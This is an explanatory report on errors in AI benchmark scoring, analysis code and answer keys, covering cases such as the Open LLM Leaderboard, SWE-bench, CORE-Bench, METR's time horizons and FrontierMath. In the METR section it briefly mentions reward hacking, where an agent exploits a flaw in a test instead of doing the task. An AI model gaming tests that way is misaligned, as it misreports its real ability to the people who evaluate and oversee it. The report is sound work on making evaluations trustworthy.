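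DROP's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the reply's words that appear in the key) with recall R (the share of the key's words that appear in the reply):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With no match, the score is 0. Fixing only the normalisation would have raised it to an F1 of 0.25, because Hugging Face lists seven words in the normalised reply and only the number is correct, which gives a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1. To give full marks, the code would also have had to discard the census passage.

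That passage was there because of the second fault. The harness ended every model's output at the first full stop. A model that answered correctly and then imitated the prompt's layout would keep writing until its next passage reached a full stop, and would lose points for the extra words. The same rule cut decimal answers short, turning 12.25 into 12. None of the five models the investigators examined closely got a decimal answer right.

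A user named binhtang had independently reported the problem with the stopping rule under clefourrier's announcement, citing the exact commit, the line of code and a stored reply from Mistral 7B. The recorded version and the stored output made it possible to locate the fault, as a lineage record should. They had not been enough to reveal it in the first place, since every model on the leaderboard had gone through the same code.

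Hugging Face cut the stored replies at the first line break and re-scored them, and the new DROP scores agreed well with the other tests. But re-scoring could not recover the missing decimals. In 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the model had started it correctly before the harness cut it off. Many other replies ended in a number that might have been incomplete. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The update had already taken eight years of GPU time, and Hugging Face removed DROP instead.

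EleutherAI had copied the official DROP code very closely, faults included. A check against the reference implementation would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Other tests had similar faults. Hugging Face acknowledged in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that GSM8K, a mathematics test from the same 2023 update, cut replies off at a colon, which penalised wordy models. Stopping at a line break, which Hugging Face had suggested as a better stopping point for DROP, can also fail. Berriche and colleagues found in 2026 that RedSage-Bench stops replies at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 produces while still reasoning, before it gives an answer. Letting the model finish and removing its reasoning before scoring raised its score by 85.9 points.

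### Math-Verify and the unexpected format

The leaderboard's later mathematics test, MATH-Hard, contained 1,324 competition problems of the highest difficulty. Models had to end each response with a set sentence stating the final answer, in the format shown in five worked examples. The scoring code extracted the answer from that sentence, converted it to a mathematical expression and compared it with the answer key.

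Consider a problem whose answer is 7/9. A model ends its reply with "the sum of the infinite geometric series is `\frac{7}{9}`", in the LaTeX notation that mathematicians use for typesetting. The answer is correct, but the required sentence is missing. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) includes a case of this kind, which the old code and its replacement, a parser called Math-Verify, treat differently:

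| Step | Old scoring code | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | Looks for the set sentence and finds nothing | Finds the fraction |
| Convert it | Has nothing to convert | Reads it as 7/9 |
| Compare it with the key | Wrong | Right |

The old code could still mishandle an answer given in the required sentence. It reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0, and it did not accept 0.333333 as a match for 1/3.

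Users had complained months earlier. In September 2024, SandInTheDunes, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, passed on another user's observation that the model's raw answers were correct but the leaderboard had counted them as invalid. The maintainers replied that this was deliberate, because a good model should be able to follow the format of its examples. Following a format is a reasonable skill to test, but it differs from mathematical ability, and the leaderboard combined the two in one percentage.

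In February 2025, Hugging Face changed its mind and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted to that version of the leaderboard. The average model was credited with 61 more solved problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Qwen models more than doubled their scores and DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, because they usually put answers in a LaTeX box that the old code could not read. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in the mathematics ranking. The first four places in the overall ranking stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more. Hugging Face doesn't state whether it reused stored replies, which would have been enough to rescore the models with a new parser.

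The new parser, Math-Verify, also makes errors. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and tested several scoring programs on them. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the rewrites in its default setup and 53.8% in a setup for plain expressions. The two setups disagreed on 49.9% of the answer pairs they both judged. These rewrites are artificial and real models may seldom produce them, so the rates don't show how far a benchmark score would move. But because the result can depend on the setup, a record that names only the library is incomplete. Xin recommends also reporting the library's version, the extraction settings and the software it runs on.

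Most of these errors make models look worse than they are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic scoring, reports that rule-based answer checkers mainly fail by rejecting correct answers. One of the programs that Xin tested also accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 0.0001, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, but rejected 101 when the answer was 100.

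### Tests that SWE-bench's parser missed

Code is harder to grade than a numerical answer. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from GitHub, and the agent writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the program. The benchmark then runs the project's own tests. Tests that failed before the official fix must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass. A parser reads the results from the test log.

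In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that this parser could not handle entries that ran over two lines. In one log from Django, a web framework, the first line gave the test's name and the second read "Regression for #9362 ... ok". The parser took the words before "ok", "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. The benchmark's lists of tests that a patch must pass contained the same mistake, so they matched the parser's output. With a better parser, the team corrected the lists for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

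Some tests were also too weak. The original test for a bug in the plotting library Seaborn covered data in which the x and y values were missing together, but not data in which only one was missing. An agent's patch passed that test but crashed when only one value was missing. The team used a language model to write additional tests and reviewed disagreements by hand.

| Patches that had wrongly passed | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
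|---|---|---|
| Found with the corrected parser | 64 | 79 |
| Found with the additional tests | 170 | 92 |
| Total reported | 176 | 169 |

The first two rows add up to more than the totals, so some patches must appear in both. If the totals count each patch once, the overlap is 58 patches in Lite and 2 in Verified. The parser alone would then account for 6 of the wrong passes in Lite and 77, nearly half, of those in Verified.

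The corrections changed 18 of 44 positions on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on Verified. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%, and both fell to 53.6%. Yu and colleagues recalculated these scores without rerunning any agent, because most developers had stored their patches in a public repository. They had to leave out agents without stored patches. Re-scoring still required running the patched programs, and all the testing took 300 hours on cloud servers.

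### Two changes to one CORE-Bench score

CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on the benchmark's hardest level within about a week. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, attributes the rise to two changes.

The benchmark's team had first run the model with CORE-Agent, the team's own scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, switched the scaffold to Anthropic's Claude Code, and the score rose by about 36 points to 78% under the same automatic grading. Corrections to the grading then raised it by about 18 points to 95%.

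This split depends on the order of the changes. The team reports corrected grades only for the Claude Code run. Some of the tasks that Opus 4.5 failed with CORE-Agent may have been grading errors too, so the gap between the two scaffolds under correct grading could be larger or smaller than 36 points. Nor does Claude Code help every model, as the best automatic scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard show:

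| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Other benchmarks show similar effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores of 45.9% for Opus 4.5 with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

One of the grading errors came from an attempt to be careful. CORE-Bench's developers had run each task three times by hand, and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range where a further result should usually fall. The standard formula for three runs puts the limits at the average plus or minus

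4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 4.97s,

where s is the standard deviation of the runs. If a program gives exactly the same result each time, s is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single number. An agent that reports 0.87310001 instead of 0.8731 then fails. In other tasks, the instructions allowed more than one interpretation, and the grading accepted only one.

The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, marked eight tasks as correct, and removed a ninth because it needed a dataset that was no longer on the web. The published percentages correspond to 35 of 45 tasks correct before the corrections and 42 of 44 afterwards. That is a net gain of seven, not eight, and Kapoor's account doesn't explain the difference. A list of the old and new grades for each task would explain it.

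These errors mattered less when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks. As agents improved, grading faults caused a growing share of the remaining failures. A lineage record made when the benchmark was new would have contained the same faulty intervals, and nobody would have had much reason to look at them.

### When everyone uses the same faulty code

If two laboratories get different scores, a record of each one's scoring code can help to explain why. If they use the same faulty code, their records match and there is nothing to investigate. The cases above mostly support this:

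| Fault | What drew attention to it | Did a known code version help to locate it? | Could stored outputs correct the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU scoring | A higher score in Meta's paper | Yes | No |
| DROP scoring | Poor agreement with other tests | Yes | Partly |
| MATH-Hard parser | Higher scores reported for Qwen models elsewhere, and users' complaints | It identified the rule, which was deliberate | Yes, in principle |
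| SWE-bench parser | Researchers examining test logs | Yes | Yes, where patches existed |
| CORE-Bench grading | A strong agent's failures | No sign that it did | Yes |

People noticed the MMLU and MATH-Hard faults partly because the models' developers had published higher scores of their own. In the other cases, people noticed an implausible result or read the outputs. Outside scores and stored outputs therefore helped people suspect faults more than version numbers did, although somebody had to look at them.

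Evaluators can deliberately produce useful disagreements by running a second, independently written program. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared its results with HELM's, down to individual questions. The two pipelines agreed closely on GSM8K but diverged on four benchmarks where the output format was driving the rankings, and the paper excluded those four.

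But the second program has to be independent. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) compared five scorers on mathematics and programming tasks. On the programming tasks, three of them ran the same underlying test code, so agreement among those three would not have been evidence that the scores were correct. That code loaded the function containing the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but never called it, so it could pass programs without testing them.

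Simple checks can catch such a fault without a second laboratory. Fetanat recommends negative controls, which are wrong answers that the scorer should reject. A program that can't pass its tests would have exposed the missing call at once. Developers can also restrict what the scoring code accepts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a rule that took any standalone capital letter as the model's answer and caused errors of 32 to 41 points. The paper's main pipeline avoided the problem because it accepted only letters among the question's options.

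Fetanat fixed the faulty scorer and recalculated the results, then changed the scorer again. After the second change, the scorer gave 0 to problems whose tests it could not safely read, but it should have left them out of the total. The recalculated scores came from the version before this change. A fair comparison on the remaining problems would also require the judging models' verdicts on each problem, which Fetanat had not kept. The paper therefore gives no corrected test-based scores for the models trained on code.

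## METR's time horizons: an analysis mistake in a documented pipeline

A published result can be wrong even if the scoring code grades every attempt correctly, because mistakes can still occur in calculating the result from the grades. Calculating a percentage takes one division, but METR, a research non-profit, fits a curve. Until March 2026, its analysis code included an extra term in the fit that inflated the results of the strongest models, although METR had published both the code and the data from its runs.

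### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR gives AI agents software tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) calls this the *50% time horizon*. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent spends, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a professional two hours.

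The shortest tasks take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. In one eight-hour task, the agent tries to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The current version has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of them lack usable human times and rely on an expert's estimate.

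Each agent usually attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then models the probability of success as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5. The task length at which the agent should succeed 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it also depends on the slope.

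Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart of this trend helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

### The penalty that flattened the curve

The program has to find the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. For each agent, it should maximise the log-likelihood

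L = Σ w (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)).

The sum runs over all tasks, and S is the share of attempts that succeeded. A task from a family of n similar tasks has weight w = 1/√n, so a family of 20 has about 4.5 times the influence of a single task rather than 20 times.

Alexander Barry explains the mistake in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published on 20 March 2026. Until 3 March, the program had maximised a different quantity:

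C × L − β², with C = 10.

Subtracting β² is a form of *regularisation*, a standard technique that discourages a statistical model from fitting its data too closely. Here it penalised steep slopes, so the program produced a flatter curve than the data supported. METR corrected this by setting C to 100,000. The penalty is still in the code, but it is now too weak relative to the data to have any practical effect.

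A flatter curve raises some horizons and lowers others. Suppose the data fix an agent's success rate at p₀ for tasks of length t₀, and the curve pivots around that point. Rearranging the formula gives

log h = log t₀ + log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) / β.

If p₀ is above 50%, the last term is positive, and a smaller β makes it larger, so the horizon goes up. If p₀ is below 50%, the term is negative and the horizon goes down. With invented numbers, for one agent that succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks and another that succeeds on 30%:

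| Agent | Horizon | Slope 0.7 | Flatter slope, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% success at one hour | 50% | 3 h 21 min | 4 h 6 min |
| | 80% | 28 min | 24 min |
| 30% success at one hour | 50% | 18 min | 15 min |
| | 80% | 2.5 min | 1.5 min |

METR found the same pattern in real data, where the curve isn't fixed at a single point. The penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models, lower those of weak models, and lower the 80% horizons of all models. Correcting it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

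The correction lowered METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, by about 17%. The news site AIgazine reported the original estimate as about 14.5 hours, and the corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes. The estimate was particularly sensitive because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data beyond the horizon constrained the curve. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

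### Why the public code didn't reveal the mistake

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, disclosed the use of regularisation and described the fit as "not sensitive" to it. In the current version, Kwa and colleagues report varying a regularisation parameter between 0.01 and 0.2. If this parameter is the inverse of C, as is common, then C = 10 corresponds to 0.1, which is within the range they tested.

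But METR tested how much the setting affected the long-term trend and the date when AI might handle month-long tasks. A 20% error matters little for those estimates. With horizons doubling every 207 days, it amounts to about 67 days of progress, while the forecast had an uncertainty range of about two years. The same error is more noticeable in the published horizon of one leading model.

METR doesn't say when the mistake began or how anyone found it. The paper mentioned regularisation from the beginning, so the penalty had probably been there for about a year. According to the update list in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February, 11 days before the correction. An unusually high estimate may have prompted somebody to look at the code, but that is a guess.

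The pipeline was better documented than most. Kwa and colleagues used several issues from METR's analysis repository as extra test tasks. One includes an error message that appears to come from DVC, a tool that tracks versions of data files and the steps that produce them. In another, the problem was that the program did not reweight runs when it resampled the data to estimate uncertainty, and a maintainer resolved it in 20 minutes. METR's developers were therefore finding and correcting other faults in the same code.

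Lineage records would have shown C = 10 for every analysis, so comparing the records would not have revealed the mistake. The published uncertainty would not have raised suspicion either, because the original interval for Opus 4.6, from 6 to almost 98 hours, includes both the wrong estimate and the corrected one.

Two other checks might have flagged the mistake. The formula in the paper has no penalty, so a reviewer who compared it line by line with the code could have asked why the code had one. METR could also have tested the program on simulated data. If the simulated agent has a horizon of 12 hours and the program repeatedly returns 14, something in the analysis is wrong. This test is similar to the negative controls that Fetanat recommends for scoring code, because the tester knows the right answer in advance.

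### Recomputing the horizons from stored runs

Once METR knew about the penalty, correcting it was simple, because METR could recompute every model's horizon from the stored grades and task lengths without running any agent again. In the original study, running the models alone took about 50,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, or the equivalent, while Kwa and colleagues describe the computing needed for data analysis as "minimal". Re-scoring also works for models that their developers have withdrawn. The original GPT-3 was already unavailable in 2025, so METR had to test a close substitute.

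Barry used the same stored runs to try other curves. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Surprisingly, when Barry changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The reason is that the likelihood heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. Suppose a steep curve predicts 99.9% success on easy tasks and the agent achieves 90%. The average log-likelihood per attempt is then

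0.9 × log 0.999 + 0.1 × log 0.001 ≈ −0.69,

compared with −0.33 for a curve that predicts 90%. To avoid that cost, the program chooses a flatter curve, which raises a strong model's horizon just as the penalty did. Removing the failures allows a steeper curve and a lower horizon. Correcting C therefore removed one cause of flattening and left another.

METR (2026) explained in a January note that a more flexible curve would fit better than its two-parameter curve. The note said that the current curve was easier to understand, that there were too few tasks to support many more parameters, and that a slower method would be a burden because the analysis involves about 300,000 fits.

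In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's public data for 26 models. They assumed that all models share one relationship between human time and difficulty, but let it be a curve rather than a straight line. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than a version with a single slope for all models, which had beaten METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. They also found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

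Access to the run data made this work possible, but anyone who refits the curves from a table of successes and failures has to accept METR's grading decisions unless they can also read the trajectories. METR's reviewers check runs for *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and they sometimes change a run's grade before the analysis begins.

Corrections also have to reach everyone who has copied the old figures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its values directly from METR's analysis. If each copied value had a PROV "wasDerivedFrom" link to a particular version of the analysis, a query could list the values that need updating.

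### A study that failed most of its own audit

METR's error is unusual because a single number caused it. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026), several small analysis choices changed the conclusions. Sarkar asked eight models to list the structural parts of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions, and repeated each request to see whether the list stayed the same. Sarkar compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If one run finds parts A, B and C and another finds A, B and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

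The models averaged between 0.39 and 0.96, and Sarkar ranked them. In an audit of the study's own conclusions, only one of seven claims and assumptions remained strongly supported:

| Claim or assumption | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b is the least consistent model | Supported: it stayed last in 99% of resampled datasets |
| minimax-m2.1 is the most consistent model | Not supported: it kept first place in 68%, and had results for only three prompts |
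| The ranking doesn't depend on how repeated measurements are merged | Another reasonable rule changed four of the eight rows |
| Results settle after a certain number of runs | True in 50 or 80 of 98 cases, depending on how one setting is read |
| DeepSeek and Zhipu models were inaccessible | Withdrawn: a 60-second time limit in Sarkar's software is the leading suspect |
| Consistent answers are correct answers | Not supported: the two rankings differ |
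| Others can rerun the study | No: the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models |

Sarkar had measured some combinations of model and prompt more than once, with different time budgets. Keeping the measurement with the larger budget gave perfect consistency in 35 of 127 cases (28%), while keeping the earliest gave 26 (20%). Both rules are defensible, but Sarkar had kept the earliest without recording that rule. A hash of the analysis script could have shown that two versions of the table came from different code, but a reader would also need a description of each rule to understand the difference.

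The setting in the fourth claim is harder to document properly. Its help text described a tolerance of 0.05 as 5% of the average, but the code treated it as 0.05 of one item. A lineage record containing "tolerance = 0.05" would have been accurate but misleading without the unit.

Sarkar found every failure without repeating the original measurements, but did contact the provider again to see which models were still available and tested current models with different output limits. Most of the other checks relied on 293 stored outputs. The DeepSeek question remains open because the model is no longer available and none of the original requests to it produced a usable output. This is one small study on a specialised task, so it can't show how common such problems are, but the same checks would work on other evaluations.

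### Opus 4.6 on public and private tasks

In the March note, Barry also examined possible contamination in METR's own tests. About 15% of the current tasks are public, along with their solutions: 1 of 66 very short tasks, 28 of 157 in a set called HCAST, and all five in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take about eight hours. For most models, leaving out the public tasks raised or lowered the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

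To find the reason, Barry compared it with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks where the older model had room to improve:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: judging which option does worse | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: finding a hidden formula | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: training a small chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: solving programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
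| RE-Bench: predicting how models scale | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing a damaged model | 50% | 100% |

Nearly all of the effect comes from RE-Bench. Either training contamination or a real improvement at machine-learning research could produce this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised solutions in some simple checks. METR's explanation is that RE-Bench rewards optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is also good at in Anthropic's other tests, and that a handful of tasks can change a time horizon substantially. This is plausible, though much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the model.

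With a record of each task's public status, anyone with the run data can repeat the comparison and see how much of a model's horizon depends on public tasks. If the record also includes publication dates, they can rule out some suspected contamination, because a model can't have learned a solution from a page that appeared after its training ended.

Knowing that a task is public doesn't establish whether a model trained on it. In this case it can't separate contamination from skill either, because RE-Bench has no private tasks to compare with its public ones. Excluding the RE-Bench tasks removes the possible contamination, but also removes five long tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 does well. To distinguish contamination from skill, METR would need private tasks of similar length and type, access to the training data, or more thorough tests for memorised solutions.

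In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin used METR's repository to look up 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original benchmark. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public problems without public solutions. Witkin argues that this exposure inflated the models' performance unevenly across tasks.

Witkin's 21 out of 35 is a much higher share than Barry's 28 out of 157, but Witkin counted families in an older version, while Barry counted individual tasks in a larger one. They may also have classified tasks differently. Barry found only small changes for most models, which is evidence against a large effect if the tasks labelled private really have no solutions elsewhere on the web. A useful record would state separately whether a task's wording and its solution are public, and since when.

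### Objections about what the measure means

Other criticism concerns the choice of tasks, and accurate records would not resolve it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons of leading models rose from about one hour to four during 2025, a range in which the original benchmark had only 14 tasks. A company could therefore raise its model's measured horizon by training on a few narrow skills. Readers could count the tasks because METR published its task data, but fixing the problem would require writing more tasks.

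METR accepts some objections of this kind. In the January note, METR (2026) warns that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer visually. METR also sees no point in worrying whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, since the error on each estimate is about a factor of two in either direction. The regularisation mistake was smaller than this acknowledged uncertainty.

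The measured length of a task depends on whom METR times. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on issues from METR's repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who knew the code. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR uses times from people with little prior knowledge of the project, and a lineage record can include that fact. It would not show whether those times are a good guide to the work that AI could take over from experienced employees. The agents did worse on these issues than one would have predicted from the maintainers' times.

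## FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro: wrong answer keys and faulty tests

METR's mistake was in its analysis code, and most of the leaderboard's mistakes were in its scoring code. A benchmark's questions, answer keys and tests can also be wrong, and then every laboratory that uses the official files gets wrong scores even if its pipeline works as intended. In 2026, auditors found many such errors in two leading benchmarks, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and more in MMLU.

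### The second version of FrontierMath

Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate level to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A model taking the test can run Python code while it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a large integer, and gets one point or none. Lucky guesses are very rare, so if the answer key is wrong, almost any model that solves the problem loses the point.

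Epoch AI knew that some keys were wrong, but greatly underestimated how many. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the error rate at release at 7%, counted known but uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and assumed 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these numbers:

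| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The changelog doesn't separate wrong keys from badly worded problems. The 2025 article mentions both, along with faults in the scripts that check answers.

The low error estimate affected Epoch AI's conclusions. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI pooled every available run and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. It estimated that more runs of the same models would raise the share solved to 70% at most. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. With errors in 43% of the problems, the models may have answered some of that 20% correctly but been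 marked wrong.

### Why scores rose while rankings stayed similar

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores were higher on version 2 of FrontierMath, but the rankings were similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose a share e of the problems have keys that reject the correct answer, and a model solves a share a of all problems, sound and faulty alike. Then

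measured score = (1 − e) × a.

With e = 0.4, a model that solves 90% of the problems scores 54%, and one that solves 80% scores 48%. The ranking is the same, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six, so chance can reverse the ranking more easily. The ranking can also change if one model is unusually good at the kind of problem that has faulty keys.

*From Small to Large* (2026) shows the same pattern on a smaller scale in an audit of a medical benchmark. Removing 125 questions with doubtful answer keys raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models previously tied at 86.83% ended up 0.31 points apart.

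One model's Tier 4 score reportedly rose from 35% to 73%, more than the corrections alone can explain. Version 1 had 48 private Tier 4 problems, according to the description that Our World in Data republishes with Epoch AI's results, and version 2 has 41, so the scores correspond to 17 of 48 and 30 of 41. Even if the model kept all 17 points and gained one for each of the 12 corrected problems, it would have only 29. At least one point must have come from a new run, in which the model gave different answers or had different settings. Settings can matter. GPT-5, for example, scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 in one run with Epoch AI's standard limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% in another with ten times as many.

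### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro follows the same design as SWE-bench but has longer tasks. The agent reads a description of a new feature and can't see the tests that its code must pass. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding design faults and contamination in SWE-bench Verified. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

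In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks after reading the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran its tests and looked for common failures. A researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

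OpenAI found four main types of fault. The examples here are invented, for a task that asks for a function to export a table:

| Fault | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test requires an internal function with a particular name | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The test expects a date format that the prompt never mentions | Correct work fails |
| Low-coverage test | The test tries only an empty table | Incomplete work passes |
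| Misleading prompt | The prompt asks for commas, but the test expects semicolons | Correct work fails |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. Low-coverage tests seem especially easy to miss, because when an incorrect solution passes, there is no failure to investigate.

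The highest score is also hard to explain if most faults make correct work fail. A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 of 731 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. A model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 that the model passed despite some other main fault. The model may have guessed what the tests required, or some of the faults may affect only certain solutions. It may also have found or memorized the original developers' code, which would pass even an unreasonable test.

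These faults therefore push scores in both directions. OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Twelve models against the MMLU key

For multiple-choice questions, stored answers from several models make it easy to search for wrong keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all twelve chose the same answer and the key had a different one.

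An expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found errors in 34 of these. Yue and Vance found errors in 29 of the remaining 35 and left the other six unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone in the US buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. If the system costs $300, consumption rises by $300 and net exports fall by $300, so GDP stays the same. All twelve models answered that GDP stays the same, but the answer key incorrectly listed both net exports and GDP as falling.

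However, the method misses many errors. The set included 85 questions whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and all twelve models contradicted the old key on only 34 of them. The method would have missed the other 51, or 60%. Models may give different answers when a question is ambiguous, and one answer that matches the key is enough to prevent a flag. Training contamination could also hide errors, because a model that has memorised the key will repeat its mistakes. For the same reason, a model that matches known wrong keys unusually often may have been trained on them.

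The 63 out of 63 result is unlikely to carry over to harder tests, where models more often make the same mistake. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and the models unanimously disagree with 12 of those keys (40%). If the models also agree on a wrong answer to one in 1,000 of the sound questions, there will be about one false alarm, and 12 of 13 flags will be right. If they agree on a wrong answer to 5% of the sound questions, there will be about 49 false alarms, and only 12 of 61 flags will be right.

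Different models often make the same mistakes. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two of the models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% when the team shuffled the answers between questions. The team found 134 questions on which all readable answers agreed with each other but not with the key, and treated them only as candidates for human review. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also warns that agreement between models from different companies is not in itself evidence that they are correct.

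Even so, the questions that every model fails are a useful place to start checking for errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined another image benchmark, for which ten people had answered every question. Three or fewer of them agreed with the official answer on 13% of all questions, but on 53% of those that every model failed.

The medical audit gives a similar result for text. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw the questions and keys but not the models' answers, and a second reviewer had instructions to defend the key:

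| Group of questions | Checked | Key rejected by both |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models failed | 107 | 65 (61%) |
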